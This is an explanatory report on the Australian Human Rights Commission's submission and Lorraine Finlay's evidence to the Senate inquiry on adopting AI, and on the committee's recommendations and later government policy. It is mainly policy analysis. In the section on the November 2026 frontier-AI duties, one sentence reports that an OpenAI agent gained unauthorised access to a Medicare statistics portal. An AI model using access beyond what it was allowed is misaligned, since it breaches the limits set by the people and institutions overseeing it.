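# Lorraine Finlay, the Australian Human Rights Commission and the Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI

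## The inquiry, the Commission and Finlay's role

Lorraine Finlay is Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, one of several commissioners at the Australian Human Rights Commission (the Commission), the national human rights body. The Senate, the upper house of the Australian Parliament, held an inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) through its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (the committee). The Commission sent a written submission dated 15 May 2024, and Finlay answered senators' questions in Canberra on 20 May. The committee published an interim report in October 2024 and a final report in November. The Australian Government responded to both reports in April 2026.

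The Commission held that protecting human rights should be a central priority in how Australia develops, uses and regulates AI, which it calls a human rights-centred approach. The written submission is the Commission's and the oral evidence is Finlay's. The distinction matters because a commissioner answering a committee's questions may go further than the text her institution approved, or not as far.

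### Finlay and her office

Finlay became Human Rights Commissioner in November 2021. According to the OECD's speaker page for its *International Conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills*, she has particular responsibility for fundamental freedoms, including speech, religion, movement and association. She also leads the Commission's work on technology, business and human rights, and modern slavery. Before her appointment, she was a state prosecutor in Western Australia, an academic at Murdoch University, and the senior human trafficking specialist at Australia's mission to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Her portfolio therefore includes both freedom of speech and technology policy, which are in tension when the subject is false content online.

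Neither Finlay nor the Commission can make law, so the Commission's influence on AI regulation depends on persuading those who can. Parliament set the Commission's functions in the statute that created it. The Commission can inquire into human rights problems, try to conciliate complaints of discrimination, ask a court for leave to intervene in a case, publish guidance, and advise ministers and Parliament. It cannot order a company to withdraw an AI system or a department to stop using one. If conciliation of a discrimination complaint fails, the person who complained has to go to a federal court for a binding ruling.

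The Australian Human Rights Commission ran a three-year national investigation, the Human Rights and Technology Project, which ended with a final report in 2021, as the Commission recounted in *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Edward Santow, Finlay's predecessor, led the project. In 2020 the Commission also published a technical paper on algorithmic bias, meaning unfair results produced by a system's data or design. It later worked with the Actuaries Institute on guidance about AI and discrimination in insurance.

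The Commission sent the 2023 document as a submission on 26 July to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which was consulting on how to regulate AI. It is more than fifty pages long and covers several topics that the Commission barely mentioned a year later, including neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity), facial recognition, a right to reasons for automated decisions, and human rights impact assessments. Its first recommendation was that the government consider privacy rules that do not make individuals mainly responsible for protecting their own data. It also has a chapter on an AI safety commissioner, an earlier version of the AI Commissioner that the Commission proposed in 2024.

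The 2024 submission is brief by comparison, at about nine pages before the endnotes, and the Commission refers readers to the earlier one. The Commission had therefore not necessarily dropped the topics it left out in 2024.

### The committee and its procedure

A select committee is a temporary body that the Senate creates for a single inquiry. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, in *Chapter 1*, of its final report, dates its own creation to 26 March 2024 and sets out seven terms of reference, the list of matters that the Senate told it to examine:

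- (a) trends and opportunities in AI, generative AI in particular
- (b) risks and harms, including bias, discrimination and error
- (c) international approaches to reducing the risks
- (d) uses that benefit citizens, the environment or economic growth
- (e) ways to foster a responsible AI industry in Australia
- (f) threats to democracy and to trust in institutions from generative AI
- (g) environmental impacts of AI and ways to limit them

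The Commission organised its submission around (b), (c), (f) and (g). It said little about industry policy, which takes up a large part of the final report.

No party had a majority among the committee's six full members. Parliament of Australia's *Members* page for the final report lists two senators from Labor, the governing party (Tony Sheldon, the chair, and Lisa Darmanin), two from the opposition Coalition (James McGrath and Linda Reynolds), one from the Greens (David Shoebridge, the deputy chair) and one independent, David Pocock. Another Labor senator, Varun Ghosh, was a participating member, who could take part but not vote. Darmanin replaced Fatima Payman in the middle of the year, after Finlay had testified. The printed final report lists Reynolds as a Labor senator, but this is a misprint, as she and McGrath wrote their *Dissenting report* as the committee's Coalition members.

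According to *Why you could see deepfake ads*, a news agency story published by SBS when the interim report came out, a majority of committee members had not endorsed the report, and four of the six disagreed over its content. Shoebridge and Pocock wanted faster action on deepfakes (realistic but false images, video or recordings of real people), while McGrath and Reynolds feared rushed limits on speech. The committee's final report still called the document its "majority interim report". Recommendations attributed to the committee may therefore come from a text that most of its senators had qualified or opposed.

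Anyone may make a submission to a Senate inquiry. A submission is a written argument that the committee normally publishes but need not answer. The committee then invites some people to a hearing, where senators question witnesses and the exchange is recorded in Hansard, Parliament's official record. The committee counted 245 public submissions to this inquiry, although Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* to the final report lists number 245 as "Confidential". It held six days of hearings between May and September 2024, five in Canberra and one in Sydney.

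At the end of the inquiry, the committee tables its report, which means formally presenting it to the Senate. The report's recommendations to the government have no legal force. Members who disagree can attach a dissenting report or additional comments.

The last step is the government response. Gill (2023), writing for the Parliamentary Library, explained that the government usually answers each recommendation in one sentence, saying that it supports the recommendation, agrees in part or in principle, merely "notes" it, or does not support it. A Senate resolution of 14 March 1973 requires the response within three months. Governments regularly miss that deadline, and Gill found no apparent consequence when they do. At the time, the oldest report still without a response dated from 2002.

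Under this procedure, the government formally replies to a proposal in the Commission's submission only if the committee, or a senator writing separately, turns it into a recommendation. Unions, universities, law bodies, technology companies and rights groups also wrote to the inquiry, and several of them worked on the same questions as the Commission, so a similarity between a committee recommendation and one of the Commission's does not show that the Commission caused it.

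### The submission and the hearing

The committee published the Commission's paper as Submission 71. In it the Australian Human Rights Commission, under the title *Adopting AI in Australia* (2024), made six recommendations:

1. Strengthen existing legislation, then add AI-specific legislation if necessary for risks that current law does not reach.
2. Adopt a human rights-centred approach to developing and deploying AI.
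3. Establish a national AI Commissioner as an independent statutory office.
4. Investigate ways to identify, prevent and disrupt AI-generated disinformation and foreign interference campaigns.
5. Support independent research, to build capacity against interference through social media.
6. Work more with the private sector to understand and reduce AI's climate impact.

The Commission also made two requests in the body of the text that are not among its six numbered recommendations. It urged digital watermarks for AI-generated content "as a priority" and argued that the government should count deepfakes among high-risk uses of AI.

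Finlay appeared five days later, on the first day of hearings, in the Main Committee Room at Parliament House. She was the Commission's only witness. The final report, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), lists the day's other witnesses as the national science agency CSIRO, the Chief Scientist, the two most senior officials of the Australian Electoral Commission, the anthropologist and technologist Genevieve Bell, the Gradient Institute (a responsible AI research body), and several groups from the Australian National University. Finlay comes directly after Bell on the list, which is consistent with the committee's citations of the day's Hansard, at page 34 for Bell and pages 42 and 47 for Finlay. Santow gave evidence in Sydney the next day, by then as a director of the Human Technology Institute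 at the University of Technology Sydney.

This report relies on the committee's quotations and paraphrases of Finlay's testimony. The committee chose them to support points in its own chapters, so if they don't mention a subject, that is only weak evidence that she did not raise it. The Commission seems to have added nothing in writing afterwards. The committee's final report lists 59 sets of answers to questions on notice, which witnesses answer later in writing, and none came from the Commission.

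### The guardrails paper

When the Commission wrote its submission and Finlay spoke, the government had said it would place mandatory safeguards on "high-risk" uses of AI, but it had not decided what counted as high-risk or what kind of law would impose the safeguards. The Commission said in its submission that the meaning of "high-risk" was unclear.

*Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, a proposals paper published in September 2024, gave the government's more detailed answer. In this debate, high-risk AI means uses judged likely enough to cause serious harm that they should carry legal duties that other uses do not. The paper proposed assessing a use by the severity and extent of its possible effects on matters such as people's rights, health and safety, and legal position. It also proposed treating the most capable general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves,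 because nobody can foresee all the ways people will use them.

For high-risk AI the paper set out ten mandatory guardrails. These are duties on developers, who build the systems, and deployers, the organisations that put them to use. Developers and deployers would have to:

- set up an accountability process
- manage risks
- govern data properly
- test and monitor systems
- keep a human able to intervene
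- tell people when AI is involved
- let affected people challenge outcomes
- share information along the supply chain
- keep records
- undergo assessments of whether they comply

The paper then offered three ways of turning the guardrails into law.

| | How the guardrails become law | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1, domain by domain | Parliament or regulators write them into existing laws, one field at a time | Regulators work with laws they already know | Gaps remain wherever no existing law applies |
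| Option 2, framework law | A new Act supplies common definitions and duties, and amendments to existing laws give them effect | The same terms apply in every field | Coverage still depends on the reach of the existing laws |
| Option 3, a new AI Act | One Act imposes the guardrails directly across the whole economy, with its own enforcement | It can reach uses that no existing law covers | It may duplicate duties that businesses already have |

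The paper came out more than three months after the hearing, so neither the submission nor Finlay's evidence in May can be read as support for any of its three options. The Commission's first recommendation also does not clearly match any one of them. Strengthening existing law first resembles Option 1, but the second step, new legislation for any remaining gaps, could lead to something close to Option 3. The committee, which reported after the paper, recommended Option 3 in November. The Commission responded to the paper in a separate submission on guardrails for high-risk AI, which its website dates to 30 October 2024.

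### The order of events

The Senate first gave the committee until 19 September 2024 to report. On 17 September it extended the deadline to 26 November so that the inquiry could consider any effect of generative AI on the United States election of 5 November. In the meantime, the committee published its material on AI and democracy as an interim report.

The committee's final report dates the interim report "10 October 2023", more than five months before the committee existed. The year should be 2024. A law blogger quoted the recommendations in *Fakes* (2024) on 12 October of that year, and the Senate Committee Office counted a second report from the committee, besides the final one, in its statistics for July to December 2024. The day is a little less certain. The agency account carried by SBS dates the release to a Friday, which would be 11 October, so the committee may have tabled the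 report on the Thursday and the press may have reported it a day later. The final report was clearly released on 26 November, as the Copyright Agency (2024) recorded.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2024 | The Senate creates the committee |
| 15 May 2024 | The Commission dates its submission |
| 20 May 2024 | Finlay gives evidence in Canberra |
| September 2024 | The government publishes the guardrails paper |
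| 10 October 2024 | The committee tables its interim report, with five recommendations |
| 26 November 2024 | The committee tables its final report, with thirteen recommendations |
| 1 April 2026 | The government tables its response to both reports |

Under the three-month rule, the responses were due in January and February 2025. The Australian Government (2026) gave a single response to both reports, with a cover date of March 2026, about thirteen months after the later deadline. It also departed from the usual form that Gill described by grouping the recommendations under seven themes, from data centres to elections, and answering each group in continuous prose. As a result, readers often have to work out whether the government has accepted a particular recommendation.

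## Existing laws, new AI legislation and an AI Commissioner

### The Commission's sequence

In May 2024 the Australian Human Rights Commission proposed that the government first review existing law to find out where reform was most urgent and which statutes it could adapt to AI, and then strengthen those statutes. If the review found risks that no existing law could cover, Parliament should pass AI-specific legislation, provided this did not cause "unnecessary duplication". The Commission presented this as a way to strengthen Australia's "technology-neutral" approach, under which a law applies to a kind of conduct, such as discrimination, whatever tool someone uses. It also wanted Australia to consider the European Union's experience with its AI Act, but did not recommend copying it.

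Recommendation 1 includes the words "if necessary" but gives no test for what counts as a gap and no deadline for the review. Elsewhere in the submission, the Commission pointed out how hard it is to apply anti-discrimination law to AI systems, so it was not claiming that existing law was good enough.

Finlay kept the same order in her oral evidence and added a reason. She told the committee that discrimination law already covers advances in technology and that "the general principles don't change". She said Australia should therefore use its existing laws, adapt them where appropriate, and then work out what needs specific regulation. The committee edited this last part when it quoted her, inserting the phrase "any gaps or new issues".

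Finlay's evidence appears in the final report's second chapter, Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, directly after that of three business and governance bodies, and the committee introduced it with the word "Similarly". The Financial Services Council warned against burdening the AI industry with red tape where sector rules already exist. The Governance Institute of Australia wanted a review of how well company, privacy and consumer law deal with AI. The Digital Industry Group, an association of technology companies, wanted the government to clarify and strengthen existing frameworks before passing any AI-specific law.

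That fairly describes the steps she proposed, but her motive differed from the Financial Services Council's. The Council was concerned about the burden on business, while Finlay's example was about keeping discrimination law in use. The Human Rights Law Centre, whose concerns are closer to the Commission's, wanted a law similar to the European Act because of the transparency duties it places on developers and deployers. The Commission's May position did not fit the pattern the government had reported in January 2024 from its own consultation, in which industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to call for new ones.

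### The gaps in existing law

The committee qualified Finlay's evidence with a summary of the problems listed in the government's September guardrails paper. Parliament wrote many existing laws assuming that humans take actions and make decisions, so it is unclear how those laws make AI developers and deployers accountable. People harmed by AI may be unable to use existing law, because their case depends on how much they can find out about the system. Even people who clearly have a right may have trouble enforcing it or getting a suitable remedy. The government also admitted it was unsure which policies would address the risks, because of gaps in knowledge about how developers train models.

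All of this is consistent with the Commission's sequence of reviewing existing law to find gaps and then, under Recommendation 1, passing new laws to fill them. The point the committee introduces with "However" is a good answer to someone who thinks existing law is sufficient, but neither the Commission nor Finlay had said it was.

Parliament could amend laws that assume a human decision-maker, for example by making an organisation answer for its system's output as it would for an employee's decision. Redress is harder to fix this way, because a rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination has to learn that the employer used AI, and then how the system ranked people. If nobody had a duty to test the system or keep records, the evidence may not exist. Such duties have to apply before anyone is harmed, and the government had already concluded in January 2024 that existing laws "do not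 adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". Part of the review that the Commission welcomed in May had therefore already produced a result that supported new law.

### The Commission backs an AI Act

Within five months the Australian Human Rights Commission was asking outright for an AI Act. *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), its reply to the guardrails paper, recommended that the government "pursue option three", a single Act covering the whole economy. The reply is dated 4 October, earlier than the date on the Commission's website.

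The Commission gave the need for a consistent approach to AI governance as its reason. It did not cite the gaps in the guardrails paper or explain how this position related to what it had told the committee in May. It did cite its July 2023 submission in support, so it may not have seen this as a change of direction.

In May, the Commission wanted work on existing law to come first, with new AI legislation to follow only if needed. In October it wanted both to go ahead at the same time. It still argued that urgent reforms should not wait for an AI Act, which it wrote would be "neither a panacea nor a timely solution" to the most pressing problems. Its example was a recent criminal law on deepfake sexual material.

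The Commission also detailed what the Act should contain. It said the government should define high-risk AI through general principles and a non-exhaustive list of examples. It wanted the list to include hiring, promotion and dismissal, because an employee who cannot see how a system reached its decision may face an impossible burden of proof. It wanted to outlaw some uses, including social scoring, in which a government or company rates people on their personal, financial and political conduct. It also wanted a moratorium on using facial recognition in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects until Parliament passed a specific law.

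The Commission thought the ten guardrails were promising but weak on human rights, because none of them expressly required anyone to respect those rights. It proposed adding human rights to the guardrail on risk management, so that a developer or deployer whose product limited someone's rights would have to justify the limit. Under the guardrail on challenging outcomes, organisations would have to give people information they could understand. The Commission also asked for clear timelines and complained that the government had not implemented most of the 38 recommendations in the Commission's 2021 report.

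### The committee's first three recommendations

The committee supported Option 3 on 26 November. It rejected Option 1, the domain-by-domain approach, because it expected the result to be siloed and inconsistent. It saw merit in Options 2 and 3, and accepted that some existing laws would need amendment in any case.

The committee's main argument was that if Parliament works through the law one area at a time, some areas will get priority and rights in the others may "fall through the cracks". Because AI changes so quickly, Parliament might also have to keep revising many separate Acts. The committee conceded that one Act could duplicate existing duties, but thought that wider coverage, efficiency and consistency with other countries outweighed this. The Commission's proviso about duplication does not answer the argument about working area by area. That argument is a better objection to the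 Commission's May sequence than the list of gaps, because it would hold even if the review found every gap.

In Recommendation 1, the committee proposed dedicated, whole-of-economy legislation on high-risk uses of AI, in line with Option 3. Recommendation 2 was to define those uses by principles, with a non-exhaustive list of examples. The committee thought a list alone would miss new uses and principles alone would leave people uncertain. Recommendation 3 was to include general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, on the list. The government had asked for views in the guardrails paper on how its definition of high risk might apply to such models.

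The committee's case for Recommendation 3 is uneven. The breadth of uses and the lack of transparency both affect how much harm a model could do. The committee also cited the developers' market power, their use of copyrighted work and their "disappointing avoidance" of its questions, which may be good reasons to regulate Amazon, Google and Meta but don't show how risky a model is.

All three recommendations went further than the Commission had in May. At that time, it wanted AI-specific law only if gaps remained, and it proposed no general method for defining high risk, asking only that deepfakes count as high-risk.

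| | Commission, May 2024 | Commission, October 2024 | Committee, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-specific law | Only for gaps that remain in existing law | AI Act under Option 3, with urgent reforms alongside | AI Act under Option 3, with targeted amendments |
| Definition of high-risk AI | Should include deepfakes | Principles and a non-exhaustive list | Principles and a non-exhaustive list |
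| General-purpose models | No proposal | No proposal | On the high-risk list |
| Prohibited uses | No proposal | A banned category | No recommendation |
| AI Commissioner | Yes | Yes | No recommendation |

By November the Commission and the committee agreed on the first two rows of the table, but the committee did not cite the Commission's October submission, which had been sent to the industry department. It credited the combined definition to submitters "ranging from" the Law Council to the Tech Council. The chapter's only evidence from the Commission is Finlay's answer of 20 May. The final report therefore presents the Commission as one of those who wanted to try existing law first, although it had endorsed Option 3 weeks earlier.

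The two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, were closer to the Commission's May wording than the committee was. They did not "necessarily oppose" an AI Act, but they wanted it only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They relied on the three bodies that come before Finlay in the chapter, but left her out. They also argued that an AI Act would "invariably infringe on private sector productivity", a reason the Commission had not given.

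On Recommendations 2 and 3, McGrath and Reynolds argued that a list of high-risk uses would be redundant because sufficiently robust principles would already capture them all. They may be right about what the law would cover, but principles alone do not help a business predict how a regulator will read them. The Commission had said it wanted a list to provide this kind of practical help.

### An AI Commissioner

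The Commission had been asking for a separate AI office since 2021. Sadler's *HRC calls for an AI Safety Commissioner* reported the proposal when the government tabled the final report of Santow's three-year project. It also reported a call to halt the use of facial recognition and algorithms in important decisions until adequate protections were in place. By 2024 the Commission had dropped "Safety" from the office's proposed title.

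The Commission's 2024 submission to the committee discusses the office of AI Commissioner in one paragraph, in its discussion of bias. It describes an independent statutory body "tasked with assisting the broad adoption of AI in Australia", which would help organisations to reduce algorithmic bias and automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too heavily on automated systems. The committee quoted this passage at paragraph 5.71 of its final report, in the chapter *Automated decision-making*, under the heading "AI regulatory body". The passage does not give the office any regulatory powers. Digital Rights Watch, quoted under the same heading, wanted a body that could impose fines, ban systems and order companies to retrain them.

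In October, the Commission was clearer about the AI Commissioner's role. The government had proposed an independent regulator to monitor and enforce the guardrails, but the Commission thought those functions too narrow. It wanted the AI Commissioner to also give expert advice on complying with the law, educate the public, and help existing regulators build their capacity to deal with AI.

Finlay made a similar case late in 2024 to a separate parliamentary inquiry into AI in the public sector. According to Dudley-Nicholson's *An AI cop could help keep tech in check, inquiry hears*, Finlay said a commissioner would monitor and enforce AI rules, help set restrictions and educate the public, while making sure organisations did not miss out on AI's benefits. The Senate committee had only the May paragraph and whatever she said about the office on 20 May, not this later evidence.

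Other witnesses wanted to give the work to existing regulators. The Actuaries Institute asked the government to review what each regulator does about AI and tell the relevant ones to issue guidance, which they could do fairly quickly. Enrico Coiera, a health informatics professor, suggested that the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical products, assess clinical AI before it goes on sale. Santow called for an "uplift" that would equip regulators to apply existing laws to AI.

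The committee presented these as alternatives to a new body. That is true for some versions of such a body, but the role of the one the Commission proposed in 2021 included helping existing regulators, so Santow's 2024 evidence is compatible with that proposal. It is harder to say whether this help requires a new statutory office. Existing regulators know their own industries and can issue guidance without a new Act. But the Australian Council of Social Service pointed out that work on AI in government services was spread over many agencies, with no dedicated function for monitoring it.

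The committee noted both views but did not choose between them. None of its thirteen recommendations mentions an AI Commissioner. Recommendation 12 comes closest, with a body to monitor automated decisions in government services. Recommendation 1 may also have implied an enforcement body, because the government had proposed one with the guardrails, but the committee did not ask for the advisory and educational functions the Commission wanted.

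### The government's decisions from 2025

In *Embedding human rights into AI laws is good for business*, published under her own name in August 2025, Finlay (2025) called the proposed guardrails "targeted and proportionate" and supported an AI Act that would impose them, prohibit uses with unacceptable risks and require human oversight. She told business readers that clear rules build trust and give companies the stability to invest, nearly the opposite of what the Coalition senators had said about productivity. She wrote that new laws should still complement existing ones, but that the need for a regulatory gap analysis "must not become an excuse for inaction".

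At the May 2024 hearing, Finlay wanted to identify the gaps before deciding what needed specific regulation. By August 2025, she wanted the Act without waiting for that analysis to finish. She still saw a role for existing law, but no longer considered it a reason to delay new legislation.

The government instead said, in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 and again in its April 2026 response to the committee, that established laws would remain "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It answered Recommendations 1 to 3 together with several others, including two of Pocock's and none of the Greens', in a section on safety and regulation, but did not say whether it accepted them. The section does not mention an AI Act, the mandatory guardrails or a definition of high-risk AI. In practice this was a refusal, at least for now. The government's response resembled the first half of the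 Commission's Recommendation 1, in that it listed reforms to privacy, online safety and criminal law and promised to consider where further action was needed.

The response also described a new AI Safety Institute, with A$29.8 million in funding over four years. The institute would test advanced models and help ministers and regulators keep laws up to date, so it would do some of what the Commission wanted from an AI Commissioner. But the government said the institute "will not be a regulator", and did not describe it as an independent statutory office.

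The government changed course on 15 July 2026, when the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a national framework for AI. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. CBA Newsroom's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026) gave early 2027 as the target for making them law. A new Office of AI would design the legislation, and its announced priorities were copyright protection and energy and water rules for large data centres. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, the office is part of that department, which answers to the Prime Minister, so it is not the independent body that the Commission had proposed.

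The next day, Finlay (2026), in *Human Rights Belong at the Centre of Australia’s AI Future*, called the announcement "a welcome step" but said that an important element was missing. She wanted human rights to be "a central and express part" of the agenda, so that people could understand and challenge decisions that affect them. She did not mention an AI Act, the guardrails or an AI Commissioner, but this is weak evidence that she had dropped them, because she was writing a short newspaper article about a plan one day old. Nothing in the article conflicts with what she wrote in 2025.

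The government released consumer safety priorities for AI on 20 July, and a new Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence followed on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). A consultation paper in September covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training frontier AI (the most capable models).

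The government's November proposals came closer to creating a regulator. In June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reported that on 10 November the government announced safety duties for frontier AI companies, including rapid incident reporting and independent evaluation of models. A new AI safety regulator would oversee these duties. The article's headline describes them as already legislated, but the legislation is not due until early 2027.

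By early December 2026 the government had released draft bills on privacy and on a digital duty of care, but had not put an AI Act before Parliament. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, introduced a private member's bill on 7 September, but it deals only with automated decisions by Commonwealth agencies. In *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, Neely (2026) described the result as a series of obligations, "each on its own timetable", which is close to the fragmentation the committee had warned about.

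The November plan is closest to the committee's Recommendation 3, since frontier models are general-purpose. It does much less for Recommendation 1, because its duties fall on the companies that develop the most capable models. Under Option 3, an employer that used AI to decide whom to hire or dismiss could have had duties of its own if the law classed that use as high-risk.

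## Bias, automated decisions and other rights protections

### A human rights-centred approach

In its May submission, the Commission asked for a human rights-centred approach (Recommendation 2) but did not define it. The Commission supported the recommendation with two passages from a resolution on AI that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in March 2024.

The first passage the Australian Human Rights Commission quoted lists harms that could follow from improper design or use of AI, including discrimination, deeper inequality and arbitrary interference with privacy. In the second, the General Assembly declared that human rights must be "respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle" of AI systems. The reference to the life cycle is more useful for someone drafting a law, because it implies duties that begin when a developer chooses the training data and continue while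 the system is in use. A discrimination complaint, by contrast, normally begins after the harm.

General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, so the Commission could cite this one as evidence of what states had agreed, but not as law. Australia also has no federal human rights act that would let people enforce such rights in court. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, suggested that the government could instead consider the potential harms to people and regulate accordingly, a suggestion the committee quoted at paragraph 5.63 of its final report. This would protect people in many of the same cases, but not all. A person may be entitled to reasons for a decision even when it was correct, and a test based only on harm could miss this.

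### The hospital study

The Commission's main example of algorithmic bias was a program that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. The Commission took its account from an article by Crystal Grant for the American Civil Liberties Union. The original study is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues.

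They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital used a commercial program to pick patients for a scheme that gave extra help to people with complex health needs. The program calculated a risk score for each patient from past insurance claims. Patients in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically, and doctors considered others with fairly high scores. The program did not use race as an input, but the scores were still biased, for the following reasons:

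1. The developers wanted to identify the patients with the greatest health needs, and used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of need.
2. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.
3. The program therefore predicted lower costs for Black patients than for white patients who were just as ill.
4. The hospital treated the predicted cost as a measure of need, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

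At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They then worked with the program's manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

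The Commission correctly reported the main finding, that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help, but its explanation of the spending gap is less accurate. It attributed the gap to Black patients "having less income to spend on their health", but these patients had insurance, and the costs were for all their care, not just what they paid themselves. Obermeyer and colleagues included poverty among the likely causes, because poor people have more trouble getting to a doctor even when insured. They also suggested that race could affect spending directly, through discrimination or less trust between patients and doctors, which makes the original study a better example for a human rights body than the Commission's summary of it.

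The Commission also attributed the problem to training on past spending data. The more basic mistake was predicting cost when the hospital wanted to know about illness, and more complete spending records would not have fixed that.

### Whether machine bias is easier to correct

Finlay told the committee (paragraph 5.9) that people perceive AI-based decisions as "inherently objective and free from human prejudice and error", although AI can repeat human error, often on a large scale. Deakin Law School similarly said that when an organisation applies one algorithm to a large group, a rights violation that might have affected a few people becomes systemic. Associate Professor Alysia Blackham gave evidence about a recruitment tool that Amazon had trained mostly on men's résumés, and which then discriminated against women applying for technical jobs. Many employers can buy the same tool, so its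 bias can affect more applicants than one manager's prejudice could.

Anton van den Hengel, a professor of machine learning at the University of Adelaide, argued almost the reverse. He said that "you can ask a machine how biased it is" and get a true answer, which nobody can do with a person. Monash University also thought that people could identify patterns of bias in AI more easily and fix them sooner. The ARC Centre of Excellence on Automated Decision-Making and Society disagreed, telling the committee that controlling bias in a system's output had not yet proved effective and that even the largest technology companies struggled with it.

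The hospital study supports part of each argument. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the bias precisely, and a change to one program removed most of it, which would be much harder to do with thousands of doctors. But they needed both the scores and the medical records, which patients did not have. They also had to know to compare the scores with how ill people were. A test of how well the program predicted costs would have shown little bias, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

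Van den Hengel is therefore right that machine bias can be easier to correct, but only after someone with access to the system has looked for the right problem. This is a good reason to require testing and to let outsiders see the results, but not to worry less about AI than about human decision-makers.

### Automation bias and Robodebt

Automation bias is a problem with how people use a system, and can occur even when the system treats everyone alike. The Commission gave the example of drivers who followed satellite navigation into the ocean. Its more serious example was Robodebt, the unlawful scheme the Australian Government used between 2015 and 2019 to calculate and recover supposed welfare debts.

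Centrelink, the welfare agency, pays benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. Under Robodebt, the government took people's yearly income from tax records and often spread it evenly over every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost their job, and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the thirteen in which the person earned nothing. The person would then appear to have hidden income and to owe money, and might need old payslips to prove otherwise. In November 2019 the government conceded in a Federal Court case that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated this way.

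The Commission was right to say only that automation bias "may have also been a factor" in the harm. Officials did rely too heavily on the automated calculation, but the scheme's designers had also removed much of the human checking. More careful staff could have caught many false debts, but the averaging would still have been unlawful.

Robodebt did not need AI, since the calculation was simple arithmetic. A law that covered only AI would not have applied to it. This is why the committee's chapter deals with automated decision-making, which means using computer systems, with or without AI, to make all or part of a decision.

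Many submitters wanted to keep a human involved in automated decisions. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties wanted this for every public sector use, and wanted affected people to be able to speak to a person. Human involvement is a weaker safeguard than it seems because of automation bias: a reviewer who trusts the system may approve whatever it recommends. Peter Leonard of the Law Council wanted stricter requirements. An organisation would have to show that its system was at least as reliable as a human, and reviewers would need the skills to judge it, so that they were "not just any humans in the loop". The committee reported broad support for human involvement, but its conclusions on automated decisions do not mention automation bias.

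### Who is liable

Finlay also told the committee that no legal framework settled who was liable for harm from automated decisions. She called it "absolutely critical" that the government give a clear answer in any AI legislation (Parliament of Australia chapter, paragraph 5.51). She based this on the rule of law, because people need to know who is liable so that they can act to reduce the risk. The Commission's submission had made the narrower point that it can be hard to determine liability when an AI system discriminates unlawfully.

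The next day, Ryan Black of the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, said the question of liability was "really hard to answer" because responsibility is spread across several parties. One company may develop a model, a second may sell access to it and a third may build an application on top. If an employer then uses the application to reject a job applicant unfairly, any of the four may have contributed to the result.

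Other witnesses did have answers, but different ones:

- Joseph Longo, who chaired the corporate regulator, favoured making the business that uses the system responsible, because it is best placed to assess the risks in its own market. The Australian Council of Trade Unions wanted employers to be liable for harmful decisions they make with AI.
- Castlepoint Systems, a software company, wanted vendors to be liable when workers make wrong decisions because of what a system told them.
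- Atlassian, another software company, said liability should fall on whoever in the chain failed to do what they should have done to avoid the harm.

The ARC Centre added that consumer guarantees probably apply to the company that sells an application, but not to the developer of the underlying model.

Black's description of the supply chain is accurate, but it supports Finlay's request for legislation, because if the Tech Council finds it hard to say who is responsible, a rejected job applicant will find it harder. Parliament could make one party liable to the person harmed and let that party recover the cost from its suppliers. The employer is the obvious choice because it decided to use the tool, although a small employer may have no way to test what it bought. In the evidence the committee quoted, Finlay did not say which party she would choose. The committee acknowledged at paragraph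 5.121 that the supply chain complicates liability but made no recommendation on the subject.

### What the committee recommended

The Commission's most specific proposal for protecting rights appears in this part of the final report through Deakin Law School, which quoted the Commission's 2021 report. The 2021 report called for a law requiring a human rights impact assessment before the government uses AI to make administrative decisions. Officials would have to check that the system complied with international human rights law, that humans could properly review its decisions, and that legislation authorised and governed it. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents community organisations, thought such assessments could build on the way Parliament already checks bills against human rights, but would need more detailed standards than Australia's general AI principles.

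The question about legal authority mattered most for Robodebt. Officials received internal legal advice in 2014 that the proposed averaging was not consistent with the law, but the scheme went ahead. An impact assessment would therefore help most if someone outside the department could see it.

Digital Rights Watch wanted a federal human rights act so that people could go to court over AI that violated their rights. The committee noted at paragraph 5.123 that several groups supported rights-based regulation, but it recommended neither a human rights act nor mandatory impact assessments. It reasoned that automated decisions should meet the standards of administrative law, which already requires government decisions to be fair and open to review.

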